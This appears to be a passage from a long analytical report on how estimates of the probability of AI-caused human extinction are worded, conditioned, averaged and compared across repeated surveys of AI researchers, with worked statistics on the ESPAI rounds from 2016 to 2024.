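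After the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him in September 2026. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. If the yearly risk stayed constant, his estimate would imply a more than 50% chance of human extinction by 2100.

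Nothing he wrote supports that. In a follow-up, also in Fox Business, he said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On this view, the yearly risk is small today, climbs steeply when superintelligence arrives, and might then fall if the people who built it have kept control. A constant hazard suits asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next, but it is much less suitable for a danger that depends on a single transition, because it assumes the same risk in every later decade.

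The arrival formula gives a better idea of what Hubinger's figure could imply. His post doesn't give a probability that superintelligence arrives within ten years, so the first column below lists three possible values. The calculations assume that his figure is exactly 10%, that there is no lag and that the chance of arrival by 2100 is 95%.

| Chance of arrival by 2036 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by 2036 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
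|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 47.5% |
| (constant hazard) | – | 10% | 54% |

Even with these fairly moderate assumptions, the same ten-year estimate is compatible with anything from about 11% to 48% by 2100. The figure for 2100 is higher for someone who thinks superintelligence will probably come later in the century than for someone who expects it almost immediately, because more of the risk falls after the first ten years.

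An estimate with a short deadline is always a lower bound for longer deadlines, because every catastrophe within the decade also happens before 2100. If Hubinger gives more than 10% for the decade, he must also give more than 10% for the century and for no deadline at all. For the same reason, an estimate with a long deadline is an upper bound for shorter ones.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets Hubinger's figure beside 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei for things going "really, really badly". This comparison doesn't show that Hubinger is the least worried of the four, although a quick reading might suggest it. His figure is a minimum and covers only ten years, while the article gives no deadline for the others, so his estimate without a deadline could be higher than all of theirs.

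Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times both give the deadline as "this decade", which fits Coxon's warning but not Hubinger's. If Hubinger's 10% applied to the time left before the end of 2030, the average yearly risk would rise from about 1% to about 2.4%.

### When a deadline barely changes the answer

In the 2023 ESPAI wording test, adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by only 1.8 points and left the median at 5%. Respondents may expect nearly all of the danger to fall within the century, so the deadline excludes little, or they may have ignored the deadline and reported how worried they are about AI in general.

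A 100-year deadline need not lower a careful respondent's answer by much. Suppose respondents think that a catastrophe from AI, if it ever happens, has an 85% chance of coming within 100 years. The deadline should then lower the 16.2% mean by 15%, or 2.4 points. If everyone ignored the deadline, the mean shouldn't change. The observed drop of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.1, so it is compatible with both explanations. A 100-year deadline is too long to distinguish people who read it from people who didn't.

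A survey could test whether respondents pay attention to the deadline by randomly assigning them deadlines of 10, 30 or 100 years. In the 2023 round, the forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 24 years, so respondents who paid attention should mostly give much lower answers for 10 years than for 100. If all three groups averaged around 15%, inattention would be the natural explanation, unless the respondents also said they feared systems well short of HLMI.

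Existing data could also help show whether respondents take the 100-year deadline into account. The ESPAI also asks when people expect HLMI, so where the same people answered both questions, an analyst could group them by expected date. The deadline should lower the estimates of people who expect HLMI in the 22nd century and hardly affect those of people who expect it in the 2030s. If the deadline made no difference to the later group's estimates, that group probably wasn't taking it into account.

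It would be simpler to ask respondents when the catastrophe would happen, supposing AI causes one. Asking each person about several deadlines would tell us less, because people who see the questions together can make their answers consistent even if they would have overlooked the deadline in a single question.

If respondents take deadlines seriously, their estimates for 2100 may rise because they expect advanced AI sooner, and an analyst should try to subtract the part of the rise due to earlier timelines. If they ignore deadlines, their estimates for 2100 only measure general worry, and subtracting a timeline effect would introduce an error.

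### Conditions left unstated

An estimate without a stated condition still depends on what the person expects to happen in the meantime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists well-known p(doom) figures, with a warning that estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how AI develops, how hard alignment is and how institutions respond. The list doesn't include anyone's assumptions, and most of the people on it have probably never spelled theirs out.

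Some estimates assume that no other disaster comes first. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a report by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, describes a 2012–13 survey that asked AI researchers and others when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Under that assumption, the median dates were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

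These estimates are conditional, so an analyst can't put them straight into the arrival formula. Suppose someone agrees with the 90% but also sees a 10% chance that a nuclear war or a pandemic sets science back far enough to prevent HLMI before 2075. Their unconditional probability of arrival is 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. If the risk of catastrophe given HLMI is 20%, the probability of catastrophe by 2075 falls from 18% to about 16%. The correction is small here, but it would be larger for someone who expects a major war.

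Estimates also depend on how much safety work they assume. Paul Christiano stated his assumption explicitly in September 2026, on the day he joined OpenAI's board. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". Turning this into an estimate of catastrophe requires the chance that developers build superintelligence and the chance that they do so without better alignment.

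Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, left the same assumption open the following month. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), he put the ten-year risk at one in three and said that "it depends on what we do next". He may have averaged over what people might do, so that his figure already allows for some chance of a better safety effort. Or he may have assumed that everyone carries on as now, in which case a better effort would lower the figure.

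Policy is probably the most important condition for comparisons between years, because expectations about it can change within months. For a possible slowdown in AI development, the arithmetic is

> P(catastrophe) = P(slowdown) × risk with a slowdown + P(no slowdown) × risk without one

Marcus Williams's figure of 70% within three years covers only the last of these terms, since he assumed neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a Hindi news report, adds that he called both still quite possible. Someone who shares his 70% but thinks a slowdown would cut the risk to 5% would have an unconditional estimate of 57% if they give a slowdown a 20% chance, and 18% if they give it an 80% chance.

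If the main governments signed a treaty, that person's estimate could fall from 57% to 18% in a week without their learning anything new about AI. It could rise just as fast if the treaty collapsed. A change in unconditional estimates therefore doesn't show that people think the technology has become safer or more dangerous.

It also limits what a government can learn from an optimistic forecast. A reader commenting on an essay by the political writer Richard Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasters must be counting on governments to ban or seriously curb the technology. If a government then decided against regulation because their estimates were low, it would remove the reason they were low. I think the logic is clearly right, but nobody seems to know how many forecasters assume such regulation.

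The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports results from the LEAP panel, describes a disagreement among forecasters over how soon governments will restrict AI. Those who expected early restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that take effect in August 2026. Those who expected later ones replied that when companies hold back voluntarily, governments have less need to act. Two panel members could therefore give the same unconditional estimate of catastrophe while disagreeing about both the technology and the politics.

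Surveys can make estimates easier to compare by stating which policy condition respondents should assume. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares asked the Harvard audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

To measure the effect of a condition, researchers have to ask for estimates both with and without it. The Delphi study did this for safeguards. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that experts gave lower estimates for all 24 risks when they assumed cost-effective safeguards, although every one stayed above 5%. Researchers could use the same method for p(doom), but they can't apply the size of the drop to it, because the disasters in that study could fall far short of extinction.

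People can also drop a condition when they retell an estimate. In a lecture in November 2026, Christiano said that developing AI "along the most rapid trajectory" would mean something like a coin flip of an AI takeover. He then gave an overall chance of maybe 20% that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both remarks accurately, but its opening leaves out the condition and says that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so".

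That opening takes the 50% from one remark and the one-year deadline from the other, and it drops the rapid trajectory. Anyone compiling a list from it would record 50% within a year, two and a half times Christiano's overall figure of 20%. We also can't use the two original numbers to work out how likely he thinks the rapid trajectory is, because the 50% was about takeover and had no deadline, whereas the 20% covered a wider set of harms in a single year.

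## How much do the answer format and the choice of average change the number?

Asking people to answer in a different format can produce a very different number, even when the outcome, deadline and conditions stay the same. The choice of average can also determine whether a group seems to have become more or less worried.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.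 The institute's 2023 report on the tournament, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, gives both sets of medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical graduate's estimate for AI was nearly six orders of magnitude (powers of ten) lower when given as odds than as a percentage. In percentages, AI was 6,000 times more likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person, but in odds it was 100 times less likely. At most one of these estimates can reflect what the graduates believed.

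Both the examples and the form of the answer changed between the two surveys, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Readers argued about this in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One blamed the form, because people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, and see odds when someone is talking about lotteries. Another thought the rare examples were the more likely cause, through anchoring, in which numbers people have just seen pull their estimates toward them. The comments also include a good design for separating the two effects, in which one group would see the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and the other would see ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five, as odds.

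*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review of research on presenting risks, reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". A journalist who turns a survey's 5% into "1 in 20" therefore makes the result sound more alarming. Similarly, to express the same amount of worry, someone would need to give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. This fits the direction of the effect but hardly explains a factor of 600,000.

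AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something minuscule. It knows of only one case in which this effect has been seen. A respondent whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would write 5. Many researchers also gave answers above 10%, which are unlikely all to be confused attempts at a tiny number. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. If reflection led people towards the low numbers, this group's estimates should have been lower.

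The point about whole numbers depends on respondents starting with a number. A critic replied that they may start with a feeling, such as "extremely unlikely but not impossible", and choose whatever number sounds like that on the scale they are given. On a scale from 0 to 100, that could easily be 5. This explains answers of 5% well, but not answers of 50%, because 50% doesn't sound extremely unlikely.

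The 2023 results allow a rough check on how much this objection could change the figures, since at least 41.2% of respondents gave 10% or more under every wording. If everyone who answered below 10% on the general question really meant zero, the median would fall from 5% to zero. The mean of 16.2% would fall by at most about 3.4 points, because small answers contribute little to it. The objection therefore matters far more for the median than for the mean, unless the odds format would also have lowered the high answers, which nobody has tested on AI researchers.

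No replication seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute has planned work on this problem in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*. A commenter on the plan suggested asking people to choose a broad range first, such as 1-in-10 to 1-in-100 or 1-in-100 to 1-in-1,000, and then narrow it down.

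An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts than for the public, and probably smaller for superforecasters too. But even a smaller effect could be very large. In the XPT, the median estimates for extinction by AI were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If answering in odds cut the experts' estimates ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' a thousandfold, the medians would become 0.0003% and 0.00038%, and the experts would be less worried than the superforecasters.

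Comparisons between years are safest when the question format stays the same, as it has for the ESPAI's extinction question. For the ESPAI's timeline questions, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half in which year it would reach a given probability. A survey could likewise ask half its respondents for the probability of extinction as a percentage and the other half for odds. If both halves' answers moved in the same direction from one round to the next, the trend would not depend on which format the analyst trusts.

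### Round numbers and the jumping median

People who estimate a probability without calculating it tend to choose round numbers, so their answers cluster at 5%, 10% and 50%. Because of this clustering, called heaping, the median can stay the same when many answers change, or jump from one round number to another when only a few do.

Suppose 52 of 100 answers are 5% or less and the other 48 are 10% or more. In order of size, the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. If three people change their answers from 5% to 10%, only 49 answers are still 5% or less. The 50th and 51st are then both 10%, so the median doubles, while the mean rises by 3 × 5/100, or 0.15 percentage points.

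The median can also stay the same when opinion changes a lot. If all 48 people with high answers had raised them by 20 points, the mean would have gone up by 9.6 points and the median would still be 5%. An unchanged median over several rounds is therefore weak evidence that opinion hasn't changed.

Chance alone can move the median from 5% to 10%. If a large population had the same 52–48 split, a random sample of 1,321 people, the number who answered the general question in 2023, would have about a 7% chance of producing a median of 10%. The chance would be about 15% for a sample of 655, the number who answered the version with a deadline. When the ESPAI median rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, the two medians alone were not enough to tell whether many researchers had changed their estimates or only a few.

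Heaping can also make the usual measures of precision misleading. A commenter under the institute's announcement noted that a median's confidence interval depends on how densely the answers cluster around it. Rounding creates dense clusters, so the interval can be narrow even when individual answers are spread over many orders of magnitude. A narrow interval means that another sample would probably produce the same round number, but not that people agree.

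The simplest remedy is to report the share of people who gave at least 10%, which in the example rises from 48% to 51%. Another is to treat each round answer as a range. Suppose 32 of the 100 answers are below 5%, 20 are exactly 5%, 18 are exactly 10% and 30 are higher. The analyst spreads the 5% answers evenly between 3% and 7.5%, and the 10% answers between 7.5% and 15%. The median then rises from about 7.1% to 7.9% when the three people change their answers, whereas the ordinary median jumps from 5% to 10%. The limits of the ranges are a guess.

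Fixed answer options force respondents to round. The Harvard audience's median lay in the 40–60% bin, where a person could move from 41% to 59% without changing bins, while a move from 59% to 61% would put them in a different one. The list of options may also affect what respondents consider a normal answer. If 14 options lie below 10% and only two lie above 90%, a respondent could reasonably conclude that most people choose a low answer.

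Coarse scales also discard information that some forecasters have. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasting mass atrocities, that scales with too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That is a reason to let people answer 0.3%, but it doesn't show that someone who gives that answer for extinction can tell a 0.3% risk from a 1% risk.

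### Four averages of the same answers

The way an estimate is described can obscure which kind of average was used. In his 2024 interview, Karger described 6% as the experts' estimate of human extinction by 2100 "averaged across all of the experts", while his institute's announcement gives 6% as the median expert's answer. A listener could easily enter this median in a table of means.

Besides the median and the mean, analysts of probability estimates use two other averages. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of answers:

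> pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The last step converts the resulting odds, o, back into a probability, o/(1 + o). On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%.

Suppose the same five people answer a question in two different years, listed here in the same order each time.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 1%, 2%, 10%, 10%, 30% |
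| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 6.0% |

The median doubled, while the mean fell by almost a third. Three people became more worried, one stayed the same, and one became much less worried. The mean fell because that last person's 30-point drop was larger than the three increases combined. A newspaper could truthfully report from these answers that concern had doubled or that it had dropped sharply.

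The geometric mean has the weakness that a single answer near zero can change it a lot. If the first person had written 0.0001% in the second year instead of 1%, the mean would have been 10.4% instead of 10.6%, and the median and the trimmed mean would not have changed. The geometric mean would have been 1.0% instead of 6.0%, so it would have shown a fall since the first year. An answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four answers are. Analysts therefore drop zeros or replace them with a tiny number, and the choice of that number can determine whether the result rises or falls between years.

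There is still a serious argument for an average that gives low answers more weight. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) connects the choice of average with a judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. A 0.1% chance of a hurricane may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify significant preparations, and a 10% chance could mean evacuation, so a forecaster who confuses 0.1% with 1% has made a substantial mistake. That mistake barely changes the mean. The mean also lets an ill-informed forecaster, who gives a high probability for lack of evidence, outweigh a better-informed one who gives a low probability. A well-calibrated forecaster needs good evidence to give a very low probability, which is a reason to count that answer more heavily.

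The argument depends on calibration, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, and nobody can check that for human extinction. A respondent may write 0.0001% after careful study or because the idea sounds silly. In ESPAI, the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, which is some reason to doubt that the low answers are the informed ones.

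One reason to use the mean is that someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should adopt it as their own probability. For studying change, though, choosing the best average matters less than choosing one before seeing the results and applying it to every year. When averages move in different directions, as they do here, no single number describes what happened to the group, and a report should show the individual answers or at least the shares above a few thresholds.

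### Are the numbers too unreliable to compare?

All of this assumes that the answers are informative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates are little more than guesses. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for AI existential risk.

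Induction estimates a probability from past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Deduction uses a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but no comparable model covers technological progress and governance. That leaves subjective judgement, which a forecaster could support with a record of accurate predictions about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction, and that ordinary scoring can't detect people who overestimate rare events.

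Their thought experiment for the last point has two forecasters. F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G overestimates the probability of anything rarer than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, F's expected advantage per forecast is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Individual scores vary so much that telling F and G apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

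These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events below 1%, and F would have a 95% chance of scoring higher under the logarithmic rule after roughly a thousand of those. Larger errors would show up after fewer events. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody can collect 300 events that resemble extinction by AI. This lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

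The blogger titotal shares the concern about evidence, pointing out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trendline of deaths caused by AI so far, if anyone could establish one, would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and recommends that policymakers add tools for handling uncertainty that don't require probabilities.

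How much of this applies to comparisons over time depends on what they are meant to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the XPT medians mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". Someone who wants to know whether AI researchers have become more worried needs to measure exactly that. Even a guess with no evidence behind it is information about the person who made it, and if the error in measuring a group's worry is the same in each survey, subtracting one result from the other removes it.

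Some of the errors they describe, however, would change over time. They suggest that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community, and the strength of that signal can change as the community grows or its reputation changes. They also expect published medians to anchor later forecasts. XPT participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts, so the old median would be an obvious starting point in a later tournament. Estimates might then converge or stay the same without anyone having learned anything new.

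They also suspect that people's estimates depend mostly on the views they held when they entered the field, because there is so little evidence that could change them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the XPT didn't materially move either side. If the suspicion is right, a large change in a repeated survey's average should come mainly from newcomers. A panel could test this.

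A change in the risk itself is much harder to infer. Suppose researchers' average estimate really does rise from 5% to 8%. That rise is consistent with very different changes in the true risk. If researchers have always overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, it has risen from 0.05% to 0.08%. If they have always overestimated it by 4 percentage points, it has quadrupled from 1% to 4%. If they used to underestimate it and now estimate it correctly, it has stayed at 8%.

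Karger compares tracking beliefs about existential risk to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has covered growth, unemployment and inflation since the 1960s. The comparison is fair for recording expectations, but economists can also check a forecast of next year's inflation against the actual figure a year later, and so learn how forecasters' errors change over time.

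## What do the repeated surveys of AI researchers show?

Two of the ESPAI's questions can show whether AI researchers' catastrophe estimates have changed. The overall-impact question, used since 2016, asks respondents to assume HLMI and divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts added the extinction-or-disempowerment question in 2022. It asks for a single probability, and in its general wording the event is "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

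A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues often appears in the same series, though it is not part of the ESPAI. They used the ESPAI's method of finding respondents and asked a question similar to its question about overall impact.

| | 2016 | 2019 (Zhang) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Those two plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | Same six |
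| Invitations | 1,634 | 3,030 | About 4,270 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| **Overall impact, "extremely bad"** | | | | | |
| Median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Mean | – | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Gave 10% or more | – | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| **Extinction or disempowerment** | | | | | |
| Median, general wording | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
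| Mean, general wording | Not asked | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave 10% or more, all wordings | Not asked | Not asked | – | 44–48% | 51% |

The ESPAI respondent counts come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round. The other 2024 figures come from Portfolio. A dash means the table has no figure. The 44–48% for 2023 is calculated from the shares for the separate wordings.

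Picking one number per year from this table can produce almost any trend. The 2% from 2019 and the 10% from 2024 are both medians from surveys of AI researchers, but they are responses to different questions, and only the 2019 question assumes that human-level machines exist. Comparing them directly gives the misleading impression of a fivefold rise in five years.

### The surveys before 2022

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers to the overall-impact question in the first ESPAI round were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people may have given them, so the five figures together don't describe a typical researcher's views.

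Zhang and colleagues used a weaker definition of "human-level machine intelligence" than the ESPAI. Their machine does more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the ESPAI's HLMI outperforms people at every task. A weaker machine is presumably less able to wipe people out, so the definition by itself could have lowered the answers. The 2019 median of 2% therefore doesn't show that worry dipped after 2016 and recovered by 2022.

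The 2019 survey, unlike the ESPAI rounds, includes repeat forecasts from the same people. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to people who had answered in 2016, and 49 of them gave a second forecast for the ESPAI's original HLMI. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who responded can't explain the shift, as it could between two ESPAI rounds. However, the comparison covers only arrival dates, so it can't show whether these people became more worried about catastrophe.

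Researchers' support for safety work did rise in those years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper from the 2019 survey, reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. But the 2019 questionnaire described AI safety broadly, as work to make systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. A respondent with no fear of extinction could easily want more of that work. The share was 72% in the 2024 round, so most of the rise came between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, which used different questionnaires.

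In an even earlier survey, from 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups an earlier version of the ESPAI's question, with the same five levels of outcome.

| Group | Replies | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
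| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All four together | 170 of 549 | 18% |

An analyst who wants to extend the ESPAI back by four years has to choose which row of the earlier results to use. The mean fell to 14% by 2022 if the starting point is the combined 18%, but rose to 14% if it is the 8% from the most-cited authors, who are the closest match to people publishing at NeurIPS and ICML. The combined figure depends heavily on how many people in each group replied. It would be about 12% without respondents from the general-intelligence conferences, which people attend because they take generally intelligent machines seriously.

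The answers from the 29 most-cited authors can't serve as the first point of the later series either. These are senior people, and in the ESPAI the answers of doctoral students and other recent authors would mostly have outweighed theirs. They were also judging a weaker machine than the ESPAI's, one that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom labelled the worst outcome an existential catastrophe, while the ESPAI gives human extinction as an example of its worst outcome. Their survey is still good evidence that choosing a different group of experts can triple or quadruple the answer.

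### From 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public letters about AI risk all appeared between these two rounds, so a change of opinion should be easiest to find here. The mean answer to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question went from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The precision of that comparison depends mostly on 2022, when only 149 people received the general wording. Their answers had a standard deviation of 22.1 points. In 2023 the standard deviation was 23 points across 1,321 answers. The standard error of the difference is

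> √(22.1²/149 + 23²/1321) ≈ 1.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the change of +0.5 points, it runs from −3.3 to +4.3. The data are compatible with no change, a fall of a fifth or a rise of more than a quarter.

The true mean would have to change by about 5.4 points, or 2.8 standard errors, for the comparison to have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the mean had risen from 15.7% to 19%, the survey would probably have missed it. Adding respondents in 2023 hardly helped, because the 149 answers from 2022 contribute a standard error of 1.8 points on their own. It is fair to report no significant change, but 149 answers are too few to show that researchers did not become more worried.

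The mean answer to the loss-of-control wording fell from 20.5% in 2022 (162 people) to 19.4% in 2023 (661 people). If the answers were as spread out in 2022 as in 2023, the interval for that change is −5.6 to +3.4 points. Combining the two wordings gives a change of almost exactly zero, with an interval of about three points on either side.

The mean on the overall-impact question fell from 14% to 9%. Everyone who completed the survey was asked that question, so its samples were much larger. Suppose 500 people answered it in 2022 and 2,500 in 2023, with a standard deviation of 20 points each time. The standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, and the 5-point fall would be far larger than sampling noise. The result would also differ from the other question's, because the two changes are 5.5 points apart, or roughly two and a half standard errors of that gap.

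The median stayed at 5% while the mean fell because the answers that changed were above the median. The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. If that drop came only from answers moving from 10% to 5%, the mean would have fallen by only half a point, so most of its fall must come from larger reductions among the high answers. If another two or three percent of respondents had answered 10% in 2022, that year's median would have been 10%, and newspapers could have reported in early 2024, when the next results came out, that researchers' fear had halved.

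A different mix of respondents is unlikely to explain why the mean answer changed for only one of the two questions, since AI Impacts drew both sets of answers from the same pool and assigned the wordings at random. If respondents from the six venues surveyed in 2023 had been less worried than those from the two venues surveyed in 2022, both means should have fallen.

The assumption about HLMI could in principle produce the pattern. If researchers came to think that HLMI was less dangerous but more likely to arrive, the conditional estimate would fall while the unconditional one stayed the same. But to offset the fall from 14% to 9%, the probability of arrival would have to rise by a factor of 14/9, so it must have started at 64% or less. The means also don't fit a single calculation, because the conditional mean was lower than the unconditional one in both years.

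The more likely reason is the format of the overall-impact question. The probabilities of the five outcomes must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. A respondent who put 20% on each outcome in 2022 might, after a year of using ChatGPT to write code, raise "on balance good" to 40% and take 5 points from each of the others. "Extremely bad" would then fall to 15%, even if they hadn't thought about extinction at all. Asked for a single probability of extinction or disempowerment, the same person could repeat their old number, because it wouldn't have to add up to 100% with other answers.

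This explanation would be easy to check with the individual answers. If it is right, the respondents who gave lower probabilities for "extremely bad" in 2023 should mostly be the ones who gave higher probabilities for the good outcomes, and "on balance bad" should have fallen too. If probability shifted from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad" instead, respondents were revising how severe a bad outcome would be.

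The direct question about extinction or disempowerment is the better guide to how researchers' estimates of that risk changed, even though its interval is wide. The overall-impact question is better for ruling out the possibility that the year of public alarm made researchers as a group much more afraid. Neither question shows a large increase in fear.

### From 2023 to 2024

For the generally worded question, the median doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, a change that would look large in a headline. But the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

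Portfolio's account doesn't give the number of people who received the general wording, but 1,489 people answered one of the three wordings. If AI Impacts divided them as it did in 2023, about 750 got the general one. The intervals below assume this split and the same spread of answers as in 2023.

| Comparison of means | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023, general wording | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
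| 2023 to 2024, general wording | +2.1 | 0.0 to +4.2 |
| 2023 to 2024, all three wordings | +1.6 | +0.1 to +3.1 |
| 2022 to 2024, general wording | +2.6 | −1.3 to +6.5 |

The rise after 2023 is about the largest that chance would plausibly produce. If AI Impacts had split the 2024 sample into equal thirds, the interval for the general wording would include a small fall. Over the question's full period, from 2022 to 2024, the change can't be distinguished from zero, because the small 2022 sample again limits the comparison.

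The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more helps to explain the median. In 2024 it was 51% across all three wordings. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report 51.4% for one wording and 41.2% for another, and the share for the third must lie between 41.2% and 50%. Weighting the three by number of answers gives a combined share of 44% to 48%. The share therefore rose by 3 to 7 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. A 3-point rise could be due to chance, but a 7-point rise almost certainly isn't.

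Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when a few percent of researchers moved from below 10% to 10% or above. SMARTmania reports a median of 10% for all 1,489 answers combined, and about 760 people (51%) answered 10% or above. If about fifteen of them had written 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been 5%, as in the previous round.

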